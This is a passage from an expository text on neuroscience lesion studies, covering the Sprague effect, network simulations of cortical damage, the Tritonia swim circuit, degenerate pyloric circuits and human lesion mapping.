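After step 2, the classical explanation was that the cat could not see on its left because the lesion had cut off the visual cortex, and that the loss was permanent. Step 4 shows that both claims are false. Sprague concluded that the right colliculus could still guide vision but that inhibition from the left colliculus was suppressing it. Cutting the fibres that join the two colliculi also restored vision. This is good evidence for his explanation, because the cut removes only the connection between them.

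The source of the inhibition is less certain. Ciaramitaro, Todd and Rosenquist (1997) list destroying the substantia nigra pars reticulata on the side opposite the cortical lesion as a third operation that restores orienting. This midbrain region inhibits the colliculus, so the recovery after step 3 does not prove that the inhibition begins in the left colliculus, just as the deficit after step 1 did not prove that only the cortex can guide vision.

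Cooling a region switches it off temporarily, so it is a cleaner test than a second operation. In *Restoration of visual orienting into a cortically blind hemifield*, two cats had lost the visual areas on one side. Cooling part of the middle suprasylvian sulcus in the opposite cortex restored their orienting to nearly normal throughout the blind field, but cooling either of two neighbouring areas had no effect. In a third cat, cooling the surface layers of the opposite colliculus also restored orienting. Three cats is a small sample, but the failure at the neighbouring sites suggests that the recovery probably depended on which part of the intact hemisphere was cooled.

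These results are often explained by rivalry between the hemispheres. According to *Seeing without a Scene*, each hemisphere normally inhibits the other, so damage to one leaves the other less inhibited, and it then suppresses the damaged side even more. *Perturbation-driven paradoxical facilitation of visuospatial function* reviews this idea and another, that the second lesion restores normal interactions between the cortex and the midbrain. In both explanations, part of the deficit comes from how intact tissue behaves after the first lesion.

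### Recovering functions in an orienting network

Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (1999), in *Models of paradoxical lesion effects and rules of inference*, built models of orienting that reproduced these experimental effects, and used them to explain why single and double dissociations are unreliable. A simple sum is enough to reproduce the basic pattern. Suppose that the right colliculus receives 1 unit of activity directly from the eyes and 3 from the right visual cortex, and that the left colliculus takes away 2 through inhibition. The cat orients to the left if the total is above 0. The second row of the table shows the same network without the direct input from the eyes:

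| Direct input | Intact | Without right cortex | Without right cortex and left colliculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

With the direct input, the second lesion restores orienting, as it did in the disinhibition circuit. Without it, the second lesion removes the inhibition but leaves nothing to drive the colliculus. Both animals orient normally while intact and stop after the first lesion, so only the second lesion distinguishes them.

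In their 2000 paper, Young and colleagues proposed a more formal framework for assigning functions, in which knowing the connections is necessary but not sufficient. The sum illustrates both points. An investigator who did not know that the colliculi were connected would have no reason to look for inhibition between them, but a connection diagram would not show whether the direct input was strong enough to sustain orienting by itself. Young and colleagues also wanted definitions of function precise enough to state mathematically, since "A is for X" can mean several things.

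Young and colleagues applied the framework to a simple network that reproduces intact, lesioned and restored orienting. The lesion effects gave them detailed and reliable information about which structures contributed to which functions. Lesions can therefore be informative if the investigator has the right additional knowledge. But this was a small network, where investigators can know the connections and test many combinations of lesions. For real brains, they suggested combining lesions with evidence from several other methods.

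An explanation that works in cats may not work in monkeys. In *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input*, Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2026) temporarily silenced the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes to the visual cortex in macaques. The average visual response of 115 neurons in the colliculus on the same side fell from 43.3 to 0.8 spikes per second. Bursts of activity around eye movements were largely unchanged, so the colliculus could still fire. Silencing the opposite colliculus as well did not restore the visual responses. Katz and colleagues conclude that the direct input from the eyes is too weak to drive these neurons alone, which would put macaques in the second row of the table. Only about 5 to 10 per cent of the retina's output neurons project to the colliculus in primates, while the vast majority do in mice.

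Katz and colleagues recorded neurons firing during a temporary loss, so their experiment does not directly repeat Sprague's. Recovery can also take time. *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* describes monkeys that lost part of their primary visual cortex and could again detect spots in the affected area after a month or two. Damage to the colliculus alone caused no lasting problem with detection. But damage to both the cortex and the colliculus left the monkeys completely blind wherever the effects of the two lesions overlapped. In this experiment, the second lesion removed a route that could otherwise have supported recovery. Whether losing a colliculus helps or harms an animal with damaged visual cortex thus depends on which colliculus is lost and what inputs it has.

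### Lesions in a model of the human cortex

In *Modeling the Impact of Lesions in the Human Brain*, Alstott, Breakspear and colleagues (2009) simulated lesions across most of the cortex, whereas orienting models contain a handful of structures. They used scans of five healthy men and divided the cortex into 998 regions of about 1.5 square centimetres each. They used equations to model each region as a population of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Regions with stronger anatomical connections influence each other more in the model.

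Alstott and colleagues simulated eight minutes of resting brain activity, with no task, five times for each condition and converted it into the signal that a brain scanner would record. They then calculated how closely the signals of every pair of regions rose and fell together, a measure called functional connectivity. For each lesion, they deleted 50 neighbouring regions, about 5 per cent of the cortical surface, and counted the pairs of surviving regions whose correlation had clearly changed. Two sets of undamaged runs differed in only 91 of nearly 500,000 pairs, so very few of the changes are likely to be noise.

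Lesions of the same size had very different effects. These are some of the results for the right hemisphere:

| Centre of the lesion | Changed pairs |
|---|---|
| Anterior cingulate cortex (front of the midline) | 26,384 |
| Superior frontal cortex | 21,448 |
| Superior temporal cortex | 11,253 |
| Precuneus (back of the midline) | 8,694 |
| Motor cortex | 1,851 |
| Visual cortex | 1,621 |
| Supramarginal gyrus (parietal lobe) | 830 |

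Lesions along the midline, in parts of the frontal cortex and near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes had the widest effects. Most lesions mainly weakened correlations, often in both hemispheres, but one near the left angular gyrus strengthened correlations within the left hemisphere while weakening those between hemispheres. Small differences in location could also have large effects. The centres of the superior temporal and supramarginal lesions are less than two centimetres apart, yet the first changed more than thirteen times as many pairs as the second.

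Alstott and colleagues see a match with patients, in whom damage at the back of the midline can cause profound disorders of consciousness, while damage to visual or motor cortex causes severe deficits that are largely limited to vision or movement. Although the visual lesion is near the bottom of the table, a patient with the same damage would lose sight in part of the visual field. The number of changed pairs indicates how far a disturbance spreads, but it is a poor guide to how severe the person's deficit is.

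### Hubs and bottlenecks

If the effect of a lesion depends on connections, the connections might also predict it. An obvious predictor is whether the lesion damages a hub, which is a region that has unusually many connections (high degree) or lies on many of the shortest routes between other regions (high centrality).

Alstott and colleagues deleted regions one at a time until the network fell into separate pieces. Deleting regions at random did not break it up until almost all were gone. Deleting those with the highest degree first broke it up after about three-quarters were gone, and deleting the most central first broke it up after only 164 of the 998. They then repeated the test on networks in which each region kept the same number of connections but was connected to different regions. These networks stayed in one piece until more than 700 regions were gone, even when the most central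 were deleted first. The brain network's vulnerability therefore depends on how its connections are arranged, and counting each region's connections would not reveal it.

Kaiser, Martin and colleagues (2007), in *Simulation of Robustness against Lesions of Cortical Networks*, found a similar pattern in animals. Their macaque network had 66 areas and 608 connections, and their cat network had 56 areas and 814 connections. After each deletion, they calculated the average shortest path, which is the fewest connections a signal must cross, on average, to get from one area to another. It was about 2.4 in the intact macaque network and about 2.0 in the intact cat network.

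Random deletions lengthened the paths slowly. Deleting the most connected areas first lengthened them sharply, until the network broke into fragments with short paths inside them. Of the several kinds of artificial network Kaiser and colleagues tested, the closest match was scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have far more connections than most other nodes. Networks with the same degrees but rearranged connections reached their maximum path length after more deletions, which again shows that degree is only part of the explanation.

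Kaiser and colleagues also deleted connections, starting with those that the largest number of shortest paths run through. These are often bottlenecks, the few links between densely connected clusters of areas. The comparison with artificial networks was less clear here, because in the macaque most types of network reached their longest paths after losing a similar share of connections. From both sets of simulations, they predict that damage to hubs or bottlenecks will have dramatic effects, and that damage to areas with few connections will have mild ones. They had not yet compared these predictions with experimental lesions.

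Path length is a property of the map, so a lesion can lengthen paths without disturbing activity to the same extent. Alstott and colleagues checked this in their model with 22 lesion sites. The total degree of the deleted regions predicted the disturbance only weakly, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. Correlations for centrality reached about 0.7, but the highest came from measures of disturbance that included the deleted regions, whose functional connections vanish by definition. For the number of changed pairs among surviving regions, the correlation was 0.43 for centrality and 0.44 for degree, so each accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between lesions. The best predictor was how much of the default mode network the lesion removed (0.62). The regions in this network are active together at rest, so it may predict well partly because the model simulates rest.

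### Predicting which area takes over

A map of connections may also help find the area that could replace a lost one. *Functional compensation after lesions* (Kaiser, 2020) starts from the idea that a replacement needs inputs and outputs similar to those of the lost area. For example, an area cannot take over vision if no visual information reaches it.

The test case was kittens that lost three visual areas (17, 18 and 19) in the first weeks of life. Earlier experiments had shown that a nearby area called PMLS compensates for the loss. Some properties of its neurons after the lesion, such as sensitivity to the direction of movement, were already present to a lesser extent in intact animals. Others, such as a preference for lines at a particular angle, developed only after the lesion. Recording from PMLS after the damage would therefore give a misleading picture of its normal role.

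Kaiser compared two measures of similarity on a map of 65 regions and 1,139 connections in the cat brain. The matching index divides the number of connections that two areas share by the number that at least one of them has. If one area connects to four regions and another to five, and they share three, the index is 3/6, or 0.5. The second measure uses multidimensional scaling, a statistical method that places all the areas in a space so that those with similar connections lie close together. It takes account of the whole network, including cases where one area receives input directly that another receives through an intermediary.

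| Candidate area | Matching index (higher is more similar) | Distance in the space (lower is more similar) |
|---|---|---|
| PMLS | 0.512 | 0.33 |
| 21a | 0.525 | 0.50 |

The matching index ranked area 21a slightly ahead of PMLS, while the distance measure ranked PMLS clearly first among all the remaining regions. Kaiser concludes that comparing connections across the whole network predicts compensation better. But the evidence is thin because it consists of one known case, and Kaiser knew of no research on whether 21a also compensates. If it does, the matching index was not wrong. For now, similarity of connections is more useful for deciding where to record after a lesion than for predicting whether a function will survive.

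### Assumed dynamics and missing behaviour

The networks in Kaiser and colleagues' simulations record only whether a connection exists, not its sign or strength. Deleting a connection can never shorten the path between two surviving areas, so a second lesion cannot reopen a route that the first closed. Path length therefore cannot show a Sprague effect, even if the mapped brain has one.

Alstott and colleagues included connection strengths but had to assume most of them. The fibre estimates from the scans varied by several orders of magnitude, and fibre counts do not show how strongly one region drives another. So they kept the ranking of the connections and rescaled the values to lie close to 0.5. This is sensible, but other choices would fit the same scans. The linear networks with readout weights of (1, 1) and (3, −1) show how much a lesion's effect can depend on strengths alone.

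Regions missing from a model can also change its results. When Alstott and colleagues cut all the connections between the hemispheres in their model, activity on the two sides became completely uncorrelated. This fits observations of one patient soon after surgeons had cut the main bridge between the hemispheres. In another patient, some correlation remained decades after a similar operation. Alstott and colleagues suggest that it could come from pathways below the cortex, which their model lacks. The model also has no mechanism for recovery and covers only the immediate effects of damage. It leaves out damage to fibres that pass through the lesion, which confused the interpretation of Broca's patient.

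Above all, the model performs no task, so it cannot show a behavioural deficit. *Thalamocortical contributions to cognitive task activity* comes a little closer, with a model that predicts cortical activity during tasks from thalamic activity. To simulate a lesion, the researchers set the responses of a fifth of the thalamus to zero and measured how much worse the prediction became. They then compared the results with the lesions of patients with thalamic strokes. But this still measures only how well the model predicts activity, and inferring behaviour from activity requires separate evidence. In the even version of the four-structure network, for example, losing A halves the activity of both M and N, but the animal still performs both tasks.

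## Animals with the same behaviour and different synapses

The simulations of cortical damage had to assume how strong most connections were, and the models performed no task. Experiments on sea slugs avoid both problems. Some of the slugs' neurons are so large and so alike that an investigator can find the same neuron in every animal and measure the strength of its synapse, or junction, with another neuron. In *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility*, Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz (2014) made the same cut in many slugs that swam alike and traced the different results to one synapse. To their knowledge, this was the first direct analysis of how variation in a synapse affects a circuit's vulnerability to a particular lesion.

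### The swimming circuit of Tritonia

The sea slug *Tritonia diomedea* escapes from predatory sea stars by bending its whole body up and down for about a minute. The rhythm comes from a central pattern generator, a circuit that can produce a rhythm without rhythmic input. On each side of the brain, this circuit has three dorsal swim interneurons (DSI), one cerebral neuron 2 (C2) and one ventral swim interneuron (VSI). Briefly stimulating a nerve from the body wall triggers the swimming rhythm even in a brain removed from the animal. VSI then fires in bursts of spikes, the short electrical pulses that neurons use as signals, and the number of bursts indicates how long the swim would have lasted.

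C2 has to excite VSI for the rhythm to continue. VSI's axon, the fibre that carries its spikes, enters the pedal ganglion (a cluster of neurons) on its own side of the brain, then crosses to the pedal ganglion on the other side through a nerve bundle called PdN6. C2 can excite VSI in both ganglia, and VSI can start its spikes in either the first (its near end) or the second (its far end). Cutting PdN6 disconnects the far end, which removes connections but leaves every neuron's cell body in place.

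### One cut, many outcomes

Sakurai and colleagues cut PdN6 in 11 animals and performed a sham operation on 11 others, exposing PdN6 without cutting it. They squirted strong salt solution onto the slugs' backs and counted the bends without knowing which animals had been cut. The two groups had swum equally well before surgery. Two hours after surgery, the cut animals made fewer bends on average, but they varied widely. One no longer swam, while another made five bends, only one fewer than its sham-operated partner.

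The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rose from 0.21 to 0.64 in the cut animals and stayed roughly constant in the others. A fall in the mean alone would raise this ratio, but the variance was also significantly larger in the cut group than in the sham group.

The same thing happened in 34 isolated brains when Sakurai and colleagues cut PdN6 or blocked it with tetrodotoxin, a poison that stops spikes. The coefficient of variation for VSI bursts rose from 0.16 to 0.47. One brain went from six bursts to two, and another from six to five. Because the brains were isolated, the differences couldn't have come from tired muscles or healing wounds and must have been in the nervous system itself.

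A later review, *The Consistency of Gastropod Identified Neurons Distinguishes Intra-Individual Plasticity From Inter-Individual Variability* (Tamvacakis, Lillvis and colleagues, 2022), reports that about half the animals cannot swim after this cut. An investigator who operated on a single slug could therefore conclude that swimming requires PdN6 or that it does not, depending on the slug.

### Two places to start a spike

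At the near end, C2 directly excites VSI for a short time, then inhibits it more strongly. C2 also activates other neurons that excite VSI. If the inhibition is weak, the excitation outweighs it and VSI can start spikes there. If the inhibition is strong, VSI depends on its far end to start them. An intact slug swims either way because VSI fires if either end does, but the cut leaves only the near end.

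Sakurai and colleagues recorded from VSI's cell body and from PdN6 at the same time to find out which end each animal was using. A spike that reaches PdN6 first must have started at the far end. During a swim, 17 of the 69 animals used only the far end, five only the near end and 47 both. Animals that used only the near end lost significantly fewer bursts after the cut than those that used only the far end, although five is a small group.

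Individual bursts followed the same pattern. The cut eliminated an animal's fourth burst in 82 per cent of cases when all the spikes in that burst had started at the far end, and in 23 per cent when they had all started at the near end. More of VSI's spikes tend to start at the far end as a swim goes on, which explains why the cut usually removes the last bursts and leaves the first.

Sakurai and colleagues then measured C2's direct effect on VSI, using a salt solution that makes other neurons less likely to fire and interfere. Animals with stronger inhibition at this synapse lost more bursts after the cut, and the strength of the inhibition accounted for 44% of the variation in impairment (R² = 0.44, N = 26). The brief excitation before the inhibition was not clearly related to impairment.

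The evidence that these differences are hidden in intact animals is a little less complete. Stimulating C2 evoked between 0 and 58 spikes in VSI, and the spike count was almost unrelated to the number of bursts the intact brain produced (R² = 0.05, N = 52). Sakurai and colleagues also report no correlation between intact burst number and how strongly C2 excites the near end. But they do not show those data, and their printed p-value of 3.2 must be a misprint because a probability cannot exceed 1.

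As with the duplicate and backup circuits, recording from inside the intact network showed a difference that was not visible in its behaviour. In *Tritonia*, the recording also helped to predict the lesion's effect.

### Adjusting one synapse by computer

A correlation between inhibition and impairment could arise because animals with strong inhibition also differ in some other way. Sakurai and colleagues therefore changed the inhibition themselves with a technique called dynamic clamp. A computer reads the voltage of C2, calculates the current that a synapse would produce in VSI and injects that current through an electrode in real time. In simplified form, the current is

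I = g × S × (V_syn − V_rest)

Here g is the strength of the artificial synapse. S rises from 0 towards 1 when C2 fires, then decays over roughly a second. V_syn, the voltage towards which the synapse pulls VSI, is −80 millivolts. Because this is below VSI's resting voltage, V_rest, a positive g adds inhibition, while a negative g reverses the current and cancels some of the natural inhibition. Sakurai and colleagues matched the size of g to the inhibition they saw in each preparation.

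| PdN6 | Artificial synapse | Average change in VSI bursts from normal |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Inhibition added | No significant change (N = 18) |
| Intact | Inhibition subtracted | About 27% more (N = 9) |
| Blocked | None | About 25% fewer |
| Blocked | Inhibition added | About 58% fewer (N = 20) |
| Blocked | Inhibition subtracted | Within about 3% of normal (N = 19) |

The artificial synapse changed how the intact circuit produced the rhythm, even though the first row shows no change in the number of bursts. Before Sakurai and colleagues switched it on, VSI started some of its spikes at the near end in 8 of 16 intact preparations. With the added inhibition, every spike in all 16 started at the far end. The added inhibition also more than doubled the loss when PdN6 was blocked. Each preparation was compared with itself, so differences between animals cannot explain the result.

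After PdN6 was blocked, subtracting inhibition raised the number of bursts, whereas adding it lowered the number. In one preparation, the number of bursts fell from five to four with the block, then to one with added inhibition, and returned to five with subtracted inhibition. The average number of bursts also recovered with subtracted inhibition, though the paper gives two sets of numbers. The text reports a change from 27.7 per cent below normal to 3.3 per cent above it, while a figure legend reports a change from 21.9 per cent below normal to 3.1 per cent below it.

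But subtracting inhibition also increased the number of bursts in six of nine intact preparations. Removing enough inhibition therefore lengthens the normal swim, so the variation is not always hidden before the cut. After the block, subtraction increased the number of bursts by about 24 or 43 per cent, depending on which figures are right, compared with 27 per cent in intact preparations, so much of the rescue could come from a general boost to the rhythm. Adding inhibition provides stronger evidence because it did no detectable harm until PdN6 was blocked.

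Dynamic clamp also imitates a synapse imperfectly. Sakurai and colleagues could alter only one of the two C2–VSI pairs at a time, and they injected the current into the cell body, some distance from the real synapse, which caused unnaturally large voltage swings. Their experiment shows that changing this inhibition can alter the lesion's effect, but it gives only a rough idea of how much natural differences in the inhibition alter it.

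### Differences between animals and between days

Nobody knows why the synapse varies. The slugs came from the wild, so they may have differed in their genes or experience. The synapse may instead change over time in every animal. Tamvacakis and colleagues warn that changes within one animal are easy to mistake for differences between animals. For example, serotonin, a chemical that adjusts synapses, strengthened VSI's connections in some *Tritonia* and weakened them in others. It took almost six years to discover that the effect depended on how recently VSI had fired.

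A related slug, *Pleurobranchaea californica*, varies even in its behaviour. On any given day, fewer than 30 per cent of these animals swim in response to a strong stimulus, but an animal that does not swim one day may swim on another.

If C2's inhibition of VSI also changes from day to day, the same slug could be vulnerable to the cut on one day and resistant on another. The result also depends on how soon after surgery the test takes place, because *Tritonia* can regain the swimming rhythm within a few hours as other neurons begin to excite VSI. The extent of this recovery differs between individuals. PdN6 may therefore appear necessary in a test soon after surgery but not in a later test of the same animal.

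### Two species, one drug

In *Tritonia*, the differences were mainly in the strength of one connection. *Artificial Synaptic Rewiring Demonstrates that Distinct Neural Circuit Configurations Underlie Homologous Behaviors* (Sakurai and Katz, 2017) examines a larger difference between two other sea slugs, *Melibe leonina* and *Dendronotus iris*. Both swim by bending from side to side, probably because they inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor. Both have a pair of neurons called Si3, which has a different role in each circuit.

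The core of each circuit is a half-centre oscillator, in which neurons on the left and right inhibit each other and take turns firing. Si3 is part of this core in *Dendronotus*, but in *Melibe* other neurons form the core and Si3 regulates the length of each cycle. When Sakurai and Katz blocked Si3's synapses with the drug curare, the rhythm slowed in *Melibe* and stopped in *Dendronotus*.

When Sakurai and Katz replaced the blocked synapses with artificial ones, the normal rhythm returned in both species, so the loss of those synapses had caused the deficits. They then left the drug in place and used dynamic clamp to connect the *Dendronotus* neurons in the pattern found in *Melibe*, and the neurons began to burst again. In his account of the work, *Melibe and Dendronotus Dynamic Clamp paper*, Sakurai (2017) explains that he and Katz had long wondered what would happen if they swapped one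 species' circuit for the other's.

This is close to an ideal test of the claim that wiring determines the effect of a lesion, because Sakurai and Katz changed the wiring while keeping the same neurons. It also shows that a lesion's effect in one species may not predict its effect in another. Si3 is recognisably the same neuron in both slugs and takes part in the same kind of swimming, but someone who had studied only *Dendronotus* would wrongly expect *Melibe* to lose its rhythm without Si3's synapses.

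### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Slug experiments can compare only dozens of animals, or a few species. To find out how many different circuits could produce the same behaviour, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated 20,250,000 versions of a circuit in the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, which controls stomach movements. This circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire in a fixed order: the pacemaker (AB/PD), LP, then PY.

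Prinz and colleagues represented each group by one model neuron. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which gives 150 combinations. Seven inhibitory synapses connect the neurons, and each had five or six possible strengths, from 0 (no synapse) to 100 nanosiemens, which is enough to hold the receiving neuron at the synapse's own voltage. Each combination of neurons therefore has 135,000 possible combinations of synapse strengths.

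About 20 per cent of the circuits fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed only if all 15 measures of its rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between them, were within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. Of all the circuits, 452,516 (2.2 per cent) passed. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses covered the full range of strengths. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of the circuits that passed.

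Rhythms can differ noticeably within a range of two standard deviations, so Prinz and colleagues also picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit. For each, they found every circuit that differed from it by less than 10 per cent on all 15 measures. There were 534, 633 and 207 matches respectively, and most of their synapses still varied over the full range.

Some of the successful circuits had synapses with a strength of zero. Cutting one of these synapses has no effect, but cutting the same synapse in another circuit with the same rhythm may stop the rhythm. The collection contains the result of every such cut, because for each circuit it includes otherwise identical circuits with one synapse set to zero. Prinz and colleagues did not compare these pairs, since they were asking how precisely an animal has to tune its circuit.

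*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) gives a general reason for this freedom. A circuit has many more adjustable parameters than its output has independent features, so many settings must produce the same output. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), for example, a set of model pyloric circuits with closely matched timing still spanned more than 94 per cent of the allowed range for seven of their 15 parameters.

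Models show which circuits would work, but not which ones animals have. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to critically examine the conclusion that real circuits vary this much. Measured circuits do vary considerably, though less than the models allow. In *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, Marder (2018) reports two- to sixfold variation in many of the important parameters in the stomatogastric ganglion, whereas the synapses in the successful models ranged from absent to 100 nanosiemens.

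### Pushing similar circuits until they fail

If crabs and lobsters produce the same rhythm with different circuits, a strong enough disturbance should make them behave differently. Marder and her colleagues changed the temperature, acidity and potassium level around the pyloric circuits of crabs. All the animals coped well with large changes. They differed only when conditions were extreme enough to make the rhythm "crash".

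The type of disturbance also affects how much of the variation is visible. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness of a crustacean motor circuit* (2023) compared how circuits fail in cold and heat in two crab species whose rhythms are almost indistinguishable between individuals. In the cold, most circuits failed in a similar way: the rhythm slowed, one type of neuron (usually LP) dropped out, and then the pacemaker failed. In the heat, they failed at more varied temperatures and in too many ways for a single description to fit. The same hidden differences were present in both tests, so an investigator who had only cooled the crabs would have thought them more alike than they were.

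These results are less conclusive than those from *Tritonia*. The researchers inferred the hidden differences from the crashes, whereas Sakurai and colleagues measured the synapse in the animals they tested and then changed it. Heat also affects every neuron and synapse at once, so it is hard to tell from a crash which part was responsible.

Researchers can disturb circuits more precisely in models. Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020), in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability in the Balance of Intrinsic and Synaptic Conductances*, built 7,690 model half-centre oscillators, each with two non-identical neurons that fired alternately, about half a cycle apart. They raised or lowered one conductance at a time (roughly, how much current one type of ion channel lets through) and measured how well the circuit kept its timing. Circuits that had behaved alike responded very differently,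 but certain combinations of conductances predicted the response to a given disturbance, even when the rest of the circuit was unknown.

Onasch and Gjorgjieva propose inferring a circuit's hidden settings from how it responds to disturbances. A difference between two animals after the same lesion would then be information about their wiring rather than noise to average away. But lesions can't distinguish some circuits, such as the duplicate and backup circuits, which give identical results for every possible lesion. The approach also requires many disturbances of the same circuit, which is easy in a simulation and usually impossible in an animal.

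A circuit's response also depends on which property an investigator disturbs. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) tested 100 pyloric models with similar output and different parameters. They tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to the neurons' own ion channels. Even a single circuit can respond differently under different conditions. In *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* (2020), some models resisted a simulated drug at one temperature and were sensitive to it at another. *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes* (2026) describes a similar effect in single model neurons, which can fire in similar patterns at first but diverge as the potassium level around them changes.

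### From small circuits to larger networks

The *Tritonia* experiments show that ordinary variation between healthy animals can change the effect of a lesion. This is the degeneracy between individuals that Seghier and Price describe, and it is not limited to small circuits.

The size of the effect may carry over less well to mammals. *Tritonia* has one VSI on each side, so the strength of a single synapse can determine whether a burst occurs. In mammals, as Sakurai and colleagues point out, large groups of neurons with similar functions work together. Random differences between their synapses could largely cancel out across a group, but differences that affect the whole group, such as those caused by an animal's genes or history, would not.

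Rhythms are also unusually easy to produce in different ways, because a swim or a stomach rhythm has only a few features that must be right. There should be fewer ways to produce a behaviour that places more demands on a network. Prinz and colleagues note that real pyloric circuits also have to work under the influence of many chemicals that adjust their neurons and synapses, which might rule out some of the settings that succeeded in their simulation. How much the connections in a larger network can vary without changing its behaviour has to be measured in that network, whether it is a human brain or an artificial network trained to high accuracy. This is easier in an artificial network, where an investigator can read every connection strength before removing anything, than in a patient, where nobody can measure a synapse before a stroke and adjust it afterwards.

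## Patients: lesion maps and differences between brains

Brain imaging can show that a region is involved in a task, but not that it is necessary. Magnetic or electrical stimulation can temporarily disrupt a region, but it reaches only parts of the cortex. *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped* (Mah, Husain and colleagues, 2014) therefore describes naturally occurring lesions as the only comprehensive way to find out which regions are necessary for a human ability.

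Lesions in patients are hard to interpret. A neurologist doesn't choose where a stroke occurs or how large it is, rarely knows how the patient's brain was wired beforehand, and often tests the patient after the brain has begun to reorganise.

Even surgeons cannot freely choose where to make a lesion. In *Beyond one-to-one mappings*, Nave, Ng and colleagues (2026) studied 252 patients before and three months after the removal of a low-grade glioma, a type of brain tumour. The patients were awake for part of the operation, and the surgeons stopped cutting wherever electrical stimulation disrupted movement, language or thinking. This protects the patients, but the lesions therefore tend to spare the tissue whose loss would have been most informative.

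### When either of two systems is enough

Seghier and Price (2018), in *Interpreting and Utilising Intersubject Variability in Brain Function*, imagine a task that either of two sets of regions, X and Y, can support. As in the parallel circuit, damage to only one set causes no deficit, so neither appears necessary, although a patient who loses both cannot do the task.

Scanning healthy people does not solve the problem. Price and Friston (2002) point out in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy* that if healthy people activate both systems, a scan cannot reveal that one would have been enough. A scan can also miss a system that stays latent during the task. *Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions* (2004) distinguishes latent systems from those that are active together, which resembles the difference between the backup and duplicate circuits. It also covers degeneracy between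 people, the last row of the table.

| Arrangement | Scans of healthy people | Patients who lose only X |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses X and Y together | Both active | No deficit |
| Everyone uses X, and Y is latent | Only X active | No deficit once Y takes over |
| Some people have only X, others only Y | Varies between people | Deficit in some patients |

Reading aloud is a likely example. A reader can recognise a familiar word as a whole or convert its letters into sounds. Seghier, Lee and colleagues (2008) scanned 43 skilled readers as they read the same familiar words (*Inter-subject variability in the use of two different neuronal networks*). Some had more activity in left inferior frontal and anterior occipito-temporal regions, and others in right inferior parietal and left posterior occipito-temporal regions. In 15 of the readers, more activity in the second pair of regions was associated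 with faster whole-word reading, so the difference may partly reflect strategy.

Seghier and Price also cite lesion evidence that damage to two reading pathways impairs reading more than damage to one. This is consistent with degeneracy, but also with two pathways that each contribute separately. Stronger evidence would be a joint deficit larger than the sum of the two single deficits, which Kaufman and colleagues' interaction measure detects.

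Researchers once hoped that lesions would identify the regions necessary for a task and that imaging would identify those sufficient for it. According to *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, degeneracy forced them to accept that a behaviour may have no region that is both necessary and sufficient.

### Scanning patients who can still do the task

Price and Friston propose going back and forth between lesions and imaging, and scanning patients as well as healthy people. In practice, the test could run like this:

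1. Scan healthy people during the task and list the active regions.
2. Find patients who have lost one of these regions, X, but can still do the task. They do not need X.
3. Scan these patients during the task. The active regions should include a system that is sufficient without X.
4. Look for patients who have lost both X and a candidate from step 3, Y. If they fail the task, but patients who have lost only X or only Y succeed, then either X or Y is enough.

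*Brain regions that support accurate speech production after damage to Broca's area* is an example of steps 2 and 3. Researchers scanned patients with damage to the left pars opercularis, part of Broca's area, while the patients correctly produced invented words. None of them activated the left pars opercularis, although healthy people did. The patients activated most of the intact part of the normal speech system, including upper temporal cortex on both sides and the right pars opercularis.

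The patients also had less activity than healthy people in a neighbouring part of the left sensorimotor cortex. Activity there was also lower than in patients with damage elsewhere, even after the researchers adjusted for lesion size (0.71 against 3.43). If the tissue there was intact, the lesion had changed how a nearby region worked, which contradicts what Farah called the locality assumption.

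A region that is more active in patients has not necessarily taken over the lost function. In *Enhanced left superior parietal activation during successful speech production*, patients with damage to the left dorsal striatum, a deep structure that contributes to speech, had unusually high activity in a left parietal region when they spoke correctly. Some patients with damage elsewhere showed the same increase. In healthy people, activity there rose when words were harder to articulate and was higher in those who made more errors. The researchers concluded that the increased activity reflected effort, not the site of the lesion.

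Step 4 could distinguish a region that has taken over the lost function from one that only reflects effort, because losing the latter should not stop the patient from speaking. But it requires patients who happen to have the right pair of lesions, since researchers cannot create them.

### Reorganisation after the injury

A scan taken after a stroke does not show how the brain worked before the stroke. *How cognitive neuroscience could be more biological* discusses the neurologist Kurt Goldstein's distinction between the direct effects of damage and the changes caused by the organism's reaction to it. Over time, the two become almost impossible to separate.

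As in *Tritonia*, the result of a test can depend on when it is done. Diaschisis (disturbance of regions far from the lesion) can make the lost region seem to have done more than it did, and compensation months later can make it seem to have done less. Price (2005) adds that recovery from aphasia, a loss of language, depends on the task, the lesion site and the time since the injury, and that some reorganisation does not help recovery. So a change in a patient's scan could be a cause of recovery, a by-product of the injury or a result of trying harder.

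Seghier and Price suggest using differences between healthy people to predict recovery. If healthy people switch easily between two systems, a patient who loses one should compensate quickly. If they strongly prefer one system but can learn to use the other, recovery should take about as long as the learning. If nobody seems able to use a second system, recovery should be slower. These predictions could help distinguish recovery that uses an existing backup from recovery that requires new learning, but researchers would first have to measure the variation in many healthy people and patients.

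### Lesions that follow the blood vessels

Lesion maps can also be wrong, regardless of wiring, because some regions tend to be damaged together. The standard method divides brain images into small cubes called voxels and tests each one separately to see whether damage there goes with a deficit. It treats damage to each voxel as independent of damage to the others. But a blocked artery cuts off blood to all the tissue it supplies, so a region with no role in speech may appear to support speech because it tends to be damaged along with one that does.

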